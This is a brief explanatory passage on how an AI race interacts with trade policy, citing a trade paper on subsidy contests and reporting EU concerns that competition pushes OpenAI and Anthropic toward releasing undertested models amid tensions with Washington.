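*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism* finds that a subsidy contest can leave both countries better off when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because companies would otherwise produce too little. But this argument is about trade and doesn't account for the chance that a faster AI race causes a catastrophe.

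Rivalry also makes it harder for governments to slow AI down. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, sees a clear danger that competition will push companies to release products they haven't tested enough (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). But Bloomberg warns that formal action against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The EU may have to weigh the safety of a model against the risk of a trade dispute.
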